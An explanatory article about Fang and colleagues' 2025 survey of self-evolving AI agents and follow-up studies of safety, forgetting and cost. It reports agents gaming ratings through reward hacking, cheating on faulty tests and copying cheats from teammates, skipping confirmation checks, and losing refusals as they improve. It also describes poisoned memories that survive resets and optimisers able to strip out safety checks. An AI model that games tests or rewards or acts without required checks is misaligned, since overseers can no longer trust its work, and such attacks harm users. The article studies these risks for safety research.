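# Fang et al.'s 2025 survey of self-evolving AI agents and its open safety challenges

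## What does the survey propose, and how does an agent evolve in its framework?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model (LLM, the kind of model behind chatbots) pursues a goal over many steps. The model receives a task, makes a plan, calls tools such as a web search or a code interpreter, reads the results and decides what to do next. The full agent system includes the model and the parts around it: the prompts that instruct it, a memory that carries information between steps or sessions, the tools, and a workflow, which is the order of steps and model calls. If several agents work as a group, the system also includes a topology, the pattern of connections that determines which agents pass information to which.

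People usually write an agent's parts by hand and leave them unchanged after deployment. If the task changes, for example because a website has a new layout, somebody has to rewrite the prompt. Researchers are increasingly trying to automate that rewriting. In August 2025 Jinyuan Fang and colleagues, led from the universities of Glasgow and Sheffield, reviewed this research in *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents*, without running experiments of their own. They offer a common description of how such agents change, three principles that the changes should obey, and a list of unsolved problems.

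Fang and colleagues define a self-evolving agent as an autonomous system that keeps optimising its own components through interaction with its environment, to adapt to new tasks, contexts and resources while preserving safety and improving performance. A model fine-tuned once would not qualify. Somewhat oddly, the definition also requires safety. Read strictly, it excludes an agent that becomes both better at its job and more dangerous, even if that agent changed through the same mechanism as one that stayed safe.

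### Four stages and three laws

The survey describes four stages of development, with self-evolving agents as the last. In Model Offline Pretraining (MOP), developers train a model on a fixed body of text and deploy it frozen. In Model Online Adaptation (MOA), they keep adjusting the model after deployment, for instance by fine-tuning it on users' ratings. In Multi-Agent Orchestration (MAO), several LLM agents divide up a task and exchange messages, but people still design the workflow and communication rules. In Multi-Agent Self-Evolving (MASE), a population of agents revises its own prompts, memory, tool use and topology in response to feedback.

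Each stage requires less manual configuration than the one before, but performance does not necessarily improve. Fang and colleagues cite evidence that one large model with a well-written prompt can match elaborate multi-agent discussions on several reasoning benchmarks. MASE is also mostly a vision. They say that even the most advanced multi-agent frameworks of 2025 often depended on handcrafted workflows and manually chosen tools.

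For agents of this last kind they propose the Three Laws of Self-Evolving AI Agents, whose form echoes Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics:

1. Endure. The agent must stay safe and stable during any modification.
2. Excel. Subject to Endure, the agent must keep or improve its performance on existing tasks.
3. Evolve. Subject to Endure and Excel, the agent must be able to optimise its own components autonomously as tasks, environments or resources change.

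The words "subject to" make this a strict order, so no gain on tasks, however large, can justify a loss of safety. An agent that rejected every change would satisfy Endure and Excel as long as its surroundings did not change. Only Evolve rules out such an agent, but it ranks last, so the agent should stay as it is when Evolve conflicts with the other laws. Fang and colleagues call the laws "practical design constraints", which is a stronger claim than calling them ideals and raises the question of whether the constraints appear anywhere in the design.

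### The loop

An agent's evolution starts from the system inputs, written I. Usually the aim is to improve the agent across a whole task, so I contains a task description and a set of training examples, with a separate set of test examples to check the result. Some methods work on a single problem instead, and I then contains only one question, its answer and perhaps some context. If there are no labelled examples, an LLM can generate them.

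Next, the agent system, written A, attempts the task in an environment. The environment can be as simple as a benchmark dataset. For programming it includes a compiler and test cases, and for scientific work it may include a simulator or laboratory equipment. The environment also provides feedback, normally as a number such as accuracy or success rate. If there are no correct answers to compare with, another LLM often judges the output, and its judgment is used as a proxy for measured performance.

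The optimiser then uses the feedback to change the agent system. It might rewrite a prompt, retrain the model or rewire the connections between agents, and in some methods it also adds training examples to the inputs. The changed system runs in the environment again and produces feedback for the next round. The loop ends when the score reaches a preset threshold or stops improving. This stopping rule is hard to reconcile with the idea of an agent that adapts for its whole working life, but it describes much of the surveyed research better than that idea does, because many of the methods search for a good configuration and then stop.

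Fang and colleagues condense the optimiser's job into their equation (1):

A* = arg max O(A; I), over all A in S

S is the search space, the set of all configurations that the optimiser may consider. O is the evaluation function, which assigns a configuration A a real number based on how well it performs on the inputs I. "Arg max" means the configuration with the highest number, which is called A*. The optimiser also has a search algorithm, which does not appear in the equation. This algorithm determines how the optimiser searches S, for example by rules of thumb, gradient descent, reinforcement learning or evolutionary methods. Since S is usually far too large to search exhaustively, in practice the optimiser returns the best configuration it found, which may be much worse than A*.

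(The survey is not quite consistent about the parts of the loop. Its abstract and framework chapter have inputs, agent system, environment and optimiser, while the conclusion has "Objectives" in place of the environment. The two are easy to swap, because the environment enters the equation only through the score O.)

Almost any part of the agent system can be in S. The deepest change is to the model's own parameters. STaR, for example, fine-tunes a model on its own reasoning that led to correct answers, and Absolute Zero has one model alternate between setting problems and solving them. Changing the prompt leaves the parameters unchanged. Promptbreeder keeps a population of prompts, mutates them and retains the better ones, and the LLM can also generate the instructions for mutating them. Optimising memory means choosing what to store, retrieve and discard. MemoryBank updates its store by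 how recent and relevant an event is, an approach inspired by the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve.

An agent can learn to use the tools it has, improve their documentation by trial and error (as in the method DRAFT), or write the code for new ones (as in CREATOR). In a group of agents, the optimiser can also change which agents communicate with each other (the topology). AgentPrune removes redundant messages to save on tokens, the units of text that LLM providers bill for. G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of agents that a detector has flagged as risky. Most existing methods change one component at a time. A few change several jointly, on the view that a good prompt achieves little in a badly connected group and vice versa.

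### A worked example: AFlow

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), one of the methods in the survey, shows the loop step by step. It treats a workflow as code and searches for the code that solves the most problems. Its formula, which is equation (1) with different letters, is W* = arg max G(W, T), over all workflows W in the search space, where T is the task and G is the evaluation function.

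The inputs are a dataset of problems with known answers and a way of scoring attempts. Zhang and colleagues used six datasets, covering mathematics, programming and questions about texts. They scored mathematics by the share of problems solved, code by the share of programs that passed their tests, and text questions by F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. They used 20% of each dataset for validation and 80% for the final test. To save computation, they ran a blank workflow five times on the validation problems and kept only those on which its scores varied a lot.

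The search space could in principle include the choice of model at each step, its temperature (how random its output is), the output format, the prompt, and the code that connects the steps. Zhang and colleagues fix the first three and search over prompts and code. They also supply ready-made building blocks called operators. One has the model review and revise an answer, another combines several answers into one, and another tests a program.

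The search algorithm is a variant of Monte Carlo Tree Search, a method that grows a tree of options and spends more effort on promising branches. Each node of the tree is a complete workflow. A round goes as follows:

- The algorithm selects an existing workflow to build on, from among the top scorers and the blank starting template. Workflow i has the probability λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max)), where n is the number of candidates, sᵢ the score of workflow i and s_max the highest score. With λ = 0.2, a fifth of the probability is spread evenly and the rest favours high scores; α = 0.4 governs how strongly. Because the blank template is always a candidate, the search can start afresh at any point.
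- An LLM writes a modified version. It sees which earlier modifications of this workflow helped or failed, along with logs of the workflow's outputs and the expected answers.
- The algorithm runs the new version on the validation problems, several times over, and computes its score.
- The score and the record of the modification go into the tree. If the new version beats the best so far, it becomes the new W*.

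The process repeats until the scores converge or it reaches a set maximum number of rounds. On the six benchmarks, the resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones by 5.7% on average and those from earlier automated methods by 19.5%.

The later paper *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) shows what such a search involves for a user. The researchers ran AFlow with the recommended settings, at most 20 rounds and five validation runs, and paid about $44. The search produced a Python script that generates a first solution, prompts the model to refine it, and then has the model verify the tools the solution needs. The script doesn't change after that. To count as self-evolving under the survey's definition, a system would have to repeat the search, or something like it, as its tasks change.

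### What the equation leaves out

Neither formula contains a term for safety. Suppose workflow A solves 80% of its tasks and refuses 95% of harmful requests, while workflow B solves 84% and refuses 60%. If O is the share of tasks solved, as it is for AFlow on mathematics, an optimiser that follows equation (1) replaces A with B despite the drop in refusals, because refusals do not affect O.

O is only a placeholder, so a developer could include safety in the score, and Fang and colleagues do write that objectives in the field have widened from performance alone to cost and safety. But a combined score does not give the strict order that the Three Laws demand. Suppose O is the share of tasks solved plus w times the refusal rate. With w = 0.1, A scores 0.895 and B scores 0.900, so B still wins. With w = 0.2, A wins by 0.99 to 0.96, but a version of B that solved 89% of tasks would score 1.01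 and beat A again. Whatever the weight, a large enough gain in task performance would outweigh a loss of safety, which Endure never permits, although in some cases no available workflow achieves a large enough gain.

Constraints come closer to what the laws require. Fang and colleagues do not put the laws into notation, but one way to do it is this. Let s(A) be a safety score such as the refusal rate, s_min a floor that the developers set beforehand, p(A) the performance on tasks that the agent already handles, and A_now the system currently in use. Then:

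A_next = arg max O(A; I), over all A in S with s(A) ≥ s_min and p(A) ≥ p(A_now)

The condition on s stands for Endure, the condition on p for Excel, and the maximisation for Evolve. A floor of 95% rules out workflow B before anyone compares scores, so A stays in place. A workflow C that solved 82% and refused 96% could replace A. The floor should stay fixed, because if a rule compared each version only with its predecessor and tolerated small losses, those losses could add up.

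The order of the laws matters when the conditions can't both be met. Say users discover a new way of phrasing harmful requests, and A's refusal rate falls to 85%. The only workflow that still clears the floor, D, solves 77% of tasks, so no workflow meets both conditions in the formula as it stands. Under the Three Laws, Endure takes priority over Excel, so D replaces A and performance falls by three percentage points. The formula therefore has to let the optimiser drop the condition on p, but not the one on s, when no workflow satisfies both.

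All of this depends on how well s captures safety. A refusal rate covers only one sort of harm, since an agent that refuses every malicious request can still leak private data during legitimate tasks. Still, the gap in equation (1) matters in practice, because later experiments found losses of safety in evolved workflows.

### Checking a change before or after adoption

When the survey appeared, Hacker News user Animats objected that the Three Laws suffer from "not being checkable except in retrospect". In Fang and colleagues' loop, the optimiser updates the agent system, the updated system goes into the environment, and feedback arrives afterwards. If an update makes the agent unsafe, the evidence is the unsafe behaviour itself. Endure requires safety *during* any modification, so a breach can be measured only after it has happened. Animats compared this to programmers who edit the live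 version of their software and repair it there when something breaks.

The comparison also suggests an answer. Programmers normally make changes on a separate copy, run regression tests (which check that whatever worked before still works), merge the copy into the main version once it passes, and keep a way to undo the merge. Animats suggested much the same for agents. Fang and colleagues also write that developers must assess every step of evolution, from a new prompt to a new topology, for unintended or malicious behaviour, and they want updates to be controlled and incremental. They don't specify where in the loop that assessment takes place.

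AFlow shows that testing before adoption is feasible. It scores each new workflow on the validation problems before that workflow can become W*, and all of this happens before deployment. AFlow's only criterion is the task score, but developers could add a safety test at the same step. For methods of this type, then, the objection describes an omission that developers could repair, though how well they could repair it depends on the design of the test.

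The objection is stronger against agents that change while they work. An agent that writes to its memory in the middle of a conversation has no separate copy and no obvious moment for a test. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, by Huan-ang Gao and colleagues, is useful here because it sorts the field by what evolves, when and how. It appeared in July 2025, a few weeks before the survey by Fang and colleagues. (A later version adds "where" to the title.) "What" and "how" correspond roughly to the search space and the search algorithm, but equation (1) has no symbol for "when". Gao and colleagues distinguish changes during a task from changes between tasks, which are the ones that leave room for a check. However, their scheme has no counterpart to an ordered set of laws, so the framework of Fang and colleagues is more useful for judging whether a change is acceptable.

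### The open challenges

Fang and colleagues close with seven challenges, grouped under the Three Laws, and directions for future research. They link the directions to the four stages, not to the challenges, so the pairing of directions with challenges in the last column below is an interpretation.

| Law | Challenge | Direction that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Endure | Safety, regulation and alignment of agents that keep changing | Evolution methods that comply with the rules of a field such as medicine or law |
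| Endure | Noisy reward models and unstable optimisation | Assessment over long periods, tied to signals of lasting improvement |
| Excel | Evaluation in scientific and specialist fields, where the right answer may be in dispute | Evaluation criteria made for the field in question |
| Excel | Balance between performance and cost in multi-agent systems | Optimisers that work within limits on delay, money or energy |
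| Excel | Transfer of optimised prompts and topologies to other models | Benchmarks closer to real-world complexity |
| Evolve | Optimisation in settings with images, sound and physical space | Open-ended simulated environments |
| Evolve | Discovery and creation of tools by the agents themselves | Simulated environments in which agents refine their tools along with their prompts and memory |

The entries are short in the original too, mostly a few sentences each. The safety entry has the most support elsewhere in the survey. In the evaluation chapter, Fang and colleagues review tests such as AgentHarm, which measures whether an agent carries out malicious multi-step requests, and observe that most such tests assess an agent at a single point in time. A good result therefore applies only to the version tested. They see an urgent need for longitudinal benchmarks, which would follow one agent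 as it changes.

The abstract lists "evaluation, safety, and ethical considerations" among the survey's topics, but ethics has no section of its own. The closest the survey comes is a few lines on whether models pursue power unethically when rewarded for it, and on their poor results in tests of legal principles.

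## Does an agent stay safe when it changes its own memory, tools and workflow?

Fang and colleagues observe that most methods for optimising agents put task scores ahead of safety. If this matters in practice, some agents should become less safe as they get better at their tasks, without anyone intending it. Shao, Ren and colleagues tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), about seven weeks after the survey appeared. They define "misevolution" as self-evolution that goes wrong in unintended and possibly harmful ways, and they looked for it in agents that change their model, memory, tools or workflow.

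Many of their tests consist of harmful requests. The refusal rate is the share the agent declines, and the attack success rate is the share it carries out. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because an agent can try to comply but produce something useless.

### Models trained on their own data

Four of the models that Shao and colleagues tested came from Absolute Zero, in which a model trains on problems it sets itself. All four gave a smaller share of safe responses than the models they had started from on three sets of harmful requests. On HarmBench, one of these sets, the share fell by between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points. On RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious software, the refusal rates of the two models specialised in programming fell from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%.

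The self-generated training data consisted of ordinary coding problems with no openly harmful content, so bad examples are an unlikely cause of the decline. Shao and colleagues suspect that training for performance may overwrite shallow safety training. They also fine-tuned the smaller programming model directly on its correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. Its safe rate on HarmBench was then 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after the original method and 70.5% before any self-training. This is one comparison on one model, so the explanation remains tentative.

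Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen and trains on tasks of increasing difficulty. After training, the share of 140 risky tasks that it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Some of this increase is a real loss of caution. The original agent refused to put a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, and the trained agent did it. But some of it comes from greater competence. On a phishing website, the original agent clicked on the text box and failed to get any further, whereas the trained agent pressed the button that triggered the risk. They describe this as lost risk awareness, but judging by their log, the original agent seems to have avoided the risk because it lacked the skill to get that far.

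### Harmless memories

An agent can change its behaviour without training if it keeps notes. SE-Agent (a different system from SEAgent) extracts strategies from earlier programming tasks and adds them to its prompt for later ones. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on 50 real software problems. The share of problems it solved rose from 46% to 60%, but on RedCode-Gen its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

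The content of the memory may not have caused this. The agent with memory had a longer prompt, which included an instruction to use its past successes to complete the current task. Either the length or the instruction could make a model less likely to refuse. Shao and colleagues compared the agent only with a version that had no memory, not with one whose prompt contained neutral text of equal length.

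Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran that control in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, though on different agents and tests. They gave seven models a memory drawn only from harmless tasks, and all seven then carried out more harmful requests on each of three benchmarks. With GPT-4o, the memory raised the attack success rate on BrowserART, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, from 37% to 51%. The rate was 38% when extra system instructions of the same length replaced the memory. Across the five models in this comparison, the extra instructions raised the rate by at most 3 percentage points, and the memory raised it by 5 to 16. Length therefore explains little of the effect. The wording of the prompt in the SE-Agent experiment could still account for part of the drop there.

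Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which a harmless memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the memory explained how to do a task but not when to hold back. In others, it only helped the agent format its output correctly, so that the agent could finish a task it had previously botched. These formatting cases made up 18% to 39% of the failures on a benchmark of household tasks, depending on the model, but at most 17% on BrowserART. Part of the measured loss of safety is therefore a gain in ability, as with the phishing website. No model returned to its initial level of safety, and safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps.

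### The agent that gave refunds

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service desk for 100 rounds, with language models as the customers, the service agent and the rater. They stored the ratings in the agent's memory and checked its behaviour on ten test queries every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour remained stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. The logs show that the agent had shortly before granted a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings. This is a form of reward hacking, getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is scored.

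They then wrote 40 cases by hand, in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and ratings. Seven models gave no unsafe responses without these records, but responded unsafely 71.8% of the time on average with them. In one run, GPT-5 responded unsafely in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. In one case, a customer only asked about the exchange policy, and Gemini refunded the order. When a user reported being shot in the chest, Gemini recommended rest and deep breathing because its records gave emergency referrals a success rate of 1%. Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with the same injury to call an ambulance, despite the poor ratings for such advice.

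These records were extreme by design, with refunds succeeding 99.5% of the time and explanations of policy 2%. The 40 cases therefore show what models do with a badly skewed memory. The only evidence here on how often a memory becomes that skewed in ordinary use is the simulated service desk, which used a single model and ten test queries.

### Do newer models do better?

All the models so far date from 2025 or earlier. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested newer ones, mostly from Anthropic's Claude family. In their main experiment, an agent does a trivial chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and asks the user to confirm. The user replies with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent writes itself a note. In a new session, the agent gets a high-stakes task, such as a payment run that includes an unverified account. Without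 a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in less than 1% of runs. With a note, they skipped it in 35% to 81% of runs, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways for this to go wrong. First, the note can cover situations in which the lesson from the original interaction isn't justified, for example if "no need to ask about this file" becomes "do not ask for confirmation". Of the 599 notes they rated, 93% were broader than the user's instruction. Second, an agent can apply an accurate record too broadly. When the two models had the raw transcript instead of a note, they still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs.

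More capable models were not reliably safer. Notes from legitimate repairs of outdated software tests raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% on a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, while Claude Fable 5's rate hardly changed. The high-stakes scenarios were simulated. The agents also always had the relevant memory in view, so a deployed agent that has to retrieve one note among thousands may be affected less often.

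### Tools made and tools imported

For self-made tools, Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task was harmless, and the agent could write a tool for it and store it. The second involved a security risk. One agent, for instance, wrote a tool that decided whether a web address belonged to a trusted site by comparing the last few letters, and later used it to approve a malicious look-alike. On average, 65.5% of runs were unsafe, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. (The paper's introduction speaks of "over 76%", which is the figure for the worst model.)

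It is unclear how much of this comes from self-evolution. The stored tool was flawed in about 35% of runs, while in 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly. The experiment also didn't include agents that wrote fresh code for the second task, a comparison that matters because a model that writes insecure code will presumably do so whether or not it keeps the result.

To test imported tools, Shao and colleagues created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in popular software projects, then asked six models to package the projects as tools. The best model, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.28% of the time, and GPT-4o refused 0.27%. The models don't evolve in this test, but the results matter for self-evolving agents because they may pick up such tools without a person checking them first.

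### A workflow that picks the worst answer

The workflow experiment comes closest to directly testing the claim about task scores. Shao and colleagues ran AFlow with Qwen2.5-72B for 20 rounds on programming problems. Validation accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. On RedCode-Gen, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The winning workflow generates three answers to each request, and an "ensemble" step picks one. This makes sense for ordinary programming because the step can discard a poor attempt, but when the request is malicious, the best attempt is the most harmful one. One request was for a program that sends spam on orders from a remote server. Two of the answers only simulated contacting the server, and the third really did contact it. The ensemble step chose the working version because it matched the description most closely.

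The same step can also filter out refusals. Suppose that each of the three answers has an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and that the ensemble step always picks an attempt over a refusal. The workflow then refuses only if all three answers are refusals, which happens about 4.8% of the time (0.363³). That is close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues observed. But three answers by one model to the same request are far from independent, so other changes to the workflow may have contributed.

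The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. In a separate memory experiment, the same model started with a refusal rate of 46.3% on the same benchmark rather than 36.3%, so the set-up alone can shift the result by ten percentage points. An AI judge also scored the responses, and human experts did not check the RedCode-Gen scores, which show the largest drops. They did check the AI judges in the experiments on ratings and self-made tools, and largely agreed with them (on ratings, they disagreed in at most two of 40 cases for each model). Still, neither problem easily explains a fall from 36.3% to 5.6%.

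### Partial remedies

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each kind of change. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| What the agent changed | Measure | Before | After | With remedy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Absolute Zero, 7B base) | Safe rate | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusal rate | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory (past ratings) | Unsafe rate | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
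| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusal rate | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

Shao and colleagues briefly trained the evolved model on 1,000 safety examples. This recovered a larger share of the lost safety than the other remedies did, but the model had lost little. For memory, they told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide for itself. This did not reduce performance, as SE-Agent still solved 60% of its programming problems. For the workflow, they told the ensemble step to avoid harmful answers, which requires someone to have already identified that step as the source of the problem.

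Imported tools have no earlier state to restore. Instructing the model to assess a project's safety before packaging it raised refusals of malicious projects from 7.28% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B, and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nearly a third still got through. Shao and colleagues report no results for clean projects, so the models may have become better at spotting malicious code or just more likely to refuse any project. They also propose automatically scanning every new tool and checking it again whenever an agent reuses it, but they did not test these measures.

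Another option is to let the agent remember its refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that this largely prevented the rise in attack success, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. That trade-off is acceptable under the Three Laws, which rank Endure above Excel, but a company that sells the agent might not accept it.

None of these remedies stops a bad change before it takes effect. To do that, Shao and colleagues recommend running safety tests on every modified component before it goes live. They also recommend keeping earlier versions to fall back on. They offer this as advice and report no experiment testing it. Liang and colleagues found that the breadth of a note did not consistently predict how often the agent would act unsafely, which is a reason to test the agent's behavior as well as read its notes.

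### Private data and poisoned memories

A memory that persists across sessions can also hold personal details for much longer than the task requires. Reuse adds to the problem because information or a tool from one setting may be unsuitable in another. In an example from Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then later used it on medical records bound for a commercial team. The tool left in postal codes, ages and hospital departments, which together can identify a patient. Shao and colleagues constructed this single case and did not measure how often agents reveal what they have stored. They advise developers to remove personal identifiers automatically and retain only essential data. But an assistant's memory is often useful because it contains personal details, so "essential" will be hard to define.

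Outsiders may also plant content in a memory or a store of skills. If a web page contains a hidden malicious instruction, an ordinary agent may obey it for one session, and a reset removes it. A self-evolving agent may save the instruction as a lesson or build it into a tool, and it then survives the reset. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source framework designed around self-evolution. They report that the planted content persisted in all 40 cases and that the built-in security scanner blocked only one. (The two figures sit oddly together, but either way the scanner did very little.)

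Lin and colleagues also divided self-evolving agents into 25 combinations of component and stage of evolution, and judged that 17 of them have no effective defence. This figure is an assessment of the field, not a measured failure rate. More usefully, they point out that if a safety check is part of the architecture the agent may redesign, the optimiser can weaken or remove it like any other component. In the survey's framework, the check therefore has to lie outside the search space.

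### Cheating that spreads between agents

In MASE, the last stage of development in the survey, groups of agents evolve together, so one agent's bad habit could spread to the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined how cheating spreads in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. No agent changed its own parameters, prompts or tools, so the study tested how agents influence each other, not self-modification.

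Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The rules forbade writing code specifically to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. When that record contained a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

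Rejecting a cheat did not always stop agents who saw it later from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the rejected code cheated themselves. They could still see in the record a method that passed the test. When an honest teammate gave a warning before the system accepted the cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the cheat was already labelled "accepted". Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

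The results depend heavily on the model. Most of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat.

For self-evolving agents, the most relevant question is whether cheating carries over to later tasks. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. This seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues' finding that notes can raise cheating sharply. The results may differ because Liang's agents built up notes over several sessions and often recorded a general rule for failing tests, whereas Vaid's agents wrote theirs after a single problem.

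## Do the gains last, carry over and repay their cost?

An update can leave an agent's refusals intact but make it worse at tasks it used to do well. The second law, Excel, forbids this. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents comply. They call the failure "capability erosion", which occurs when adapting to new tasks raises an agent's error on tasks it had already learned.

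One of the systems they tested was EvoAgentX, an open-source framework that generates, runs, scores and revises workflows. Four of the survey's authors built it, and Fang and colleagues present it as the first open-source implementation of their loop.

### How an agent forgets

Yu and colleagues explain erosion with a short calculation. Think of the agent's configuration as a point on a landscape whose height is the loss (the error) on old tasks. An agent that has adapted well to those tasks sits at the bottom of a valley. The ground there is flat, so a small step costs little, and how much it costs depends on how steeply the valley curves in that direction. If g is the direction in which the new tasks pull and η the size of the step, the loss on old tasks rises by about

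(η²/2) gᵀHg

The matrix H measures how sensitive the old tasks are to changes in each direction. Suppose the agent has two settings, η = 0.1 and H = diag(4, 0), so the old tasks depend only on the first setting. If the new tasks change both settings, with g = (1, 1), then gᵀHg = 4 and the loss on the old tasks rises by (η²/2) × 4 = 0.02. If they change only the second, with g = (0, 1), that loss doesn't rise.

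The formula assumes that the agent can change by tiny amounts, as a model's parameters can. A workflow is code, and changing one line can break the whole workflow, so the formula is more of an analogy here. Yu and colleagues also found more concrete causes. EvoAgentX kept adding checks to prevent errors in long tasks, and those checks could reject unusual but valid actions. In another experiment, the agent could store at most 30 skills, and new skills replaced the ones it used least.

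Their remedy is to minimise the loss on new tasks plus λ times a penalty for disturbing what earlier tasks relied on. The penalty is larger for changing model parameters that mattered more to earlier tasks. For workflows, the optimiser gets reminders of the original workflow's aims, output rules and ways of avoiding mistakes. A larger λ protects old skills better but leaves less room to learn. As with a weighted safety score, no choice of λ guarantees compliance with the law.

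### How much it forgets

The workflow experiment used τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Yu and colleagues built a workflow on simple tasks, then let two copies evolve on complex ones, one with the penalty and one without. With GPT-5.1 as the optimiser, the copy with the penalty solved 52.8% of the simple tasks after evolving, compared with 41.8% for the other copy. The penalty did not hold back new skills either. On complex tasks that neither copy had seen, the copy with the penalty scored 33.4% and the other scored 23.9%.

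These percentages come from small numbers of tasks. The three domains had 14, 30 and 24 simple tasks, and the scores correspond to 35 and 27 solved out of 68 in a single round of evaluation. If the results are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. The gap on complex tasks is 18 tasks out of 145, and 16 of those 18 come from the retailer.

A bigger problem is that the published scores compare the two evolved workflows only with each other, not with the workflow they both started from. The 11-point difference therefore measures the penalty's effect rather than how much the agent forgot. In principle, the unprotected copy could have forgotten nothing while the protected one improved.

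The memory experiment does include a starting score. After the agent learned geometry, its average accuracy across two models on three earlier areas of mathematics fell slightly, from 83.9% to 81.6% without the penalty and to 83.3% with it. For stored skills and model parameters, the penalty improved final scores by only 0.1 to 2.6 points. The largest improvement was in number theory, which the agent learned last, so no later training could have made it forget.

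### Teams that redesign themselves

The search space grows quickly when the optimiser can also change the roles and topology of a group of agents. Four agents have 12 possible one-way links, which allow 4,096 topologies even if roles and prompts stay fixed.

GPTSwarm assigns each link a probability and uses reinforcement learning to learn which links to keep. AgentPrune starts from a connected group, learns which messages are redundant within and between rounds of discussion, and removes those links all at once. DyLAN ranks the agents and drops the least useful ones. ADAS has a "meta agent" write whole teams as Python code, including their prompts and tools.

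The survey's strongest reported result for multi-agent teams comes from OPTIMA, a method that trains models to communicate efficiently. On tasks that require a lot of information exchange, it achieved 2.8 times the performance with less than 10% of the tokens. This is compatible with the survey's evidence that one well-prompted model can match a multi-agent discussion, because discussion helps more when each agent knows something the others don't than when they all read the same question. OPTIMA also retrains the models, so a better topology alone does not explain its gain.

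Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue on theoretical grounds that one agent should do at least as well as a team for a fixed number of reasoning tokens, provided it makes good use of everything in its context. Their argument relies on the data processing inequality, which says that passing information along cannot add to it, so an agent that reads another agent's summary learns at most what the original text contained. Teams should catch up when the single agent uses its context poorly or when they get more compute. In experiments on questions that require chaining several facts, single agents matched or beat teams at equal reasoning tokens.

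### One agent and many on the same budget

A team of agents makes more model calls than a single agent, so a fair comparison has to let the single agent make more calls too. The simplest way is to have one model answer several times and take a majority vote. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a vote over five answers with six methods that design teams automatically. The reported costs include the search for a design. The table shows some of the results with GPT-5 on science questions (GPQA-Diamond), advanced mathematics (HLE-Maths) and software repairs (SWE-Bench Lite).

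| Method | Science | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 87.1%, $7 | 29.9%, $34 | 43.9%, $15 |
| Vote over five answers | 87.4%, $46 | 33.9%, $116 | 57.1%, $286 |
| AFlow | 84.1%, $275 | 32.7%, $785 | 39.1%, $998 |
| ADAS | 85.2%, $832 | 34.6%, $847 | 27.2%, $125 |
| MAS-Zero | 86.8%, $637 | 38.2%, $1,288 | 45.5%, $998 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 85.5%, $42 | 37.6%, $147 | 41.8%, $84 |

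The designed teams mostly cost more than the vote and scored lower, except in mathematics, where MAS-Orchestra beat the vote by almost four points for about a quarter more money. After an expensive search, half of the 14 final AFlow workflows that Jwalapuram and colleagues inspected were just a form of voting that ran one prompt three times and combined the answers.

The comparison slightly favours the vote, because the results table gives the vote's best score from several sets of runs. The designers also had only 32 validation problems to learn from, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

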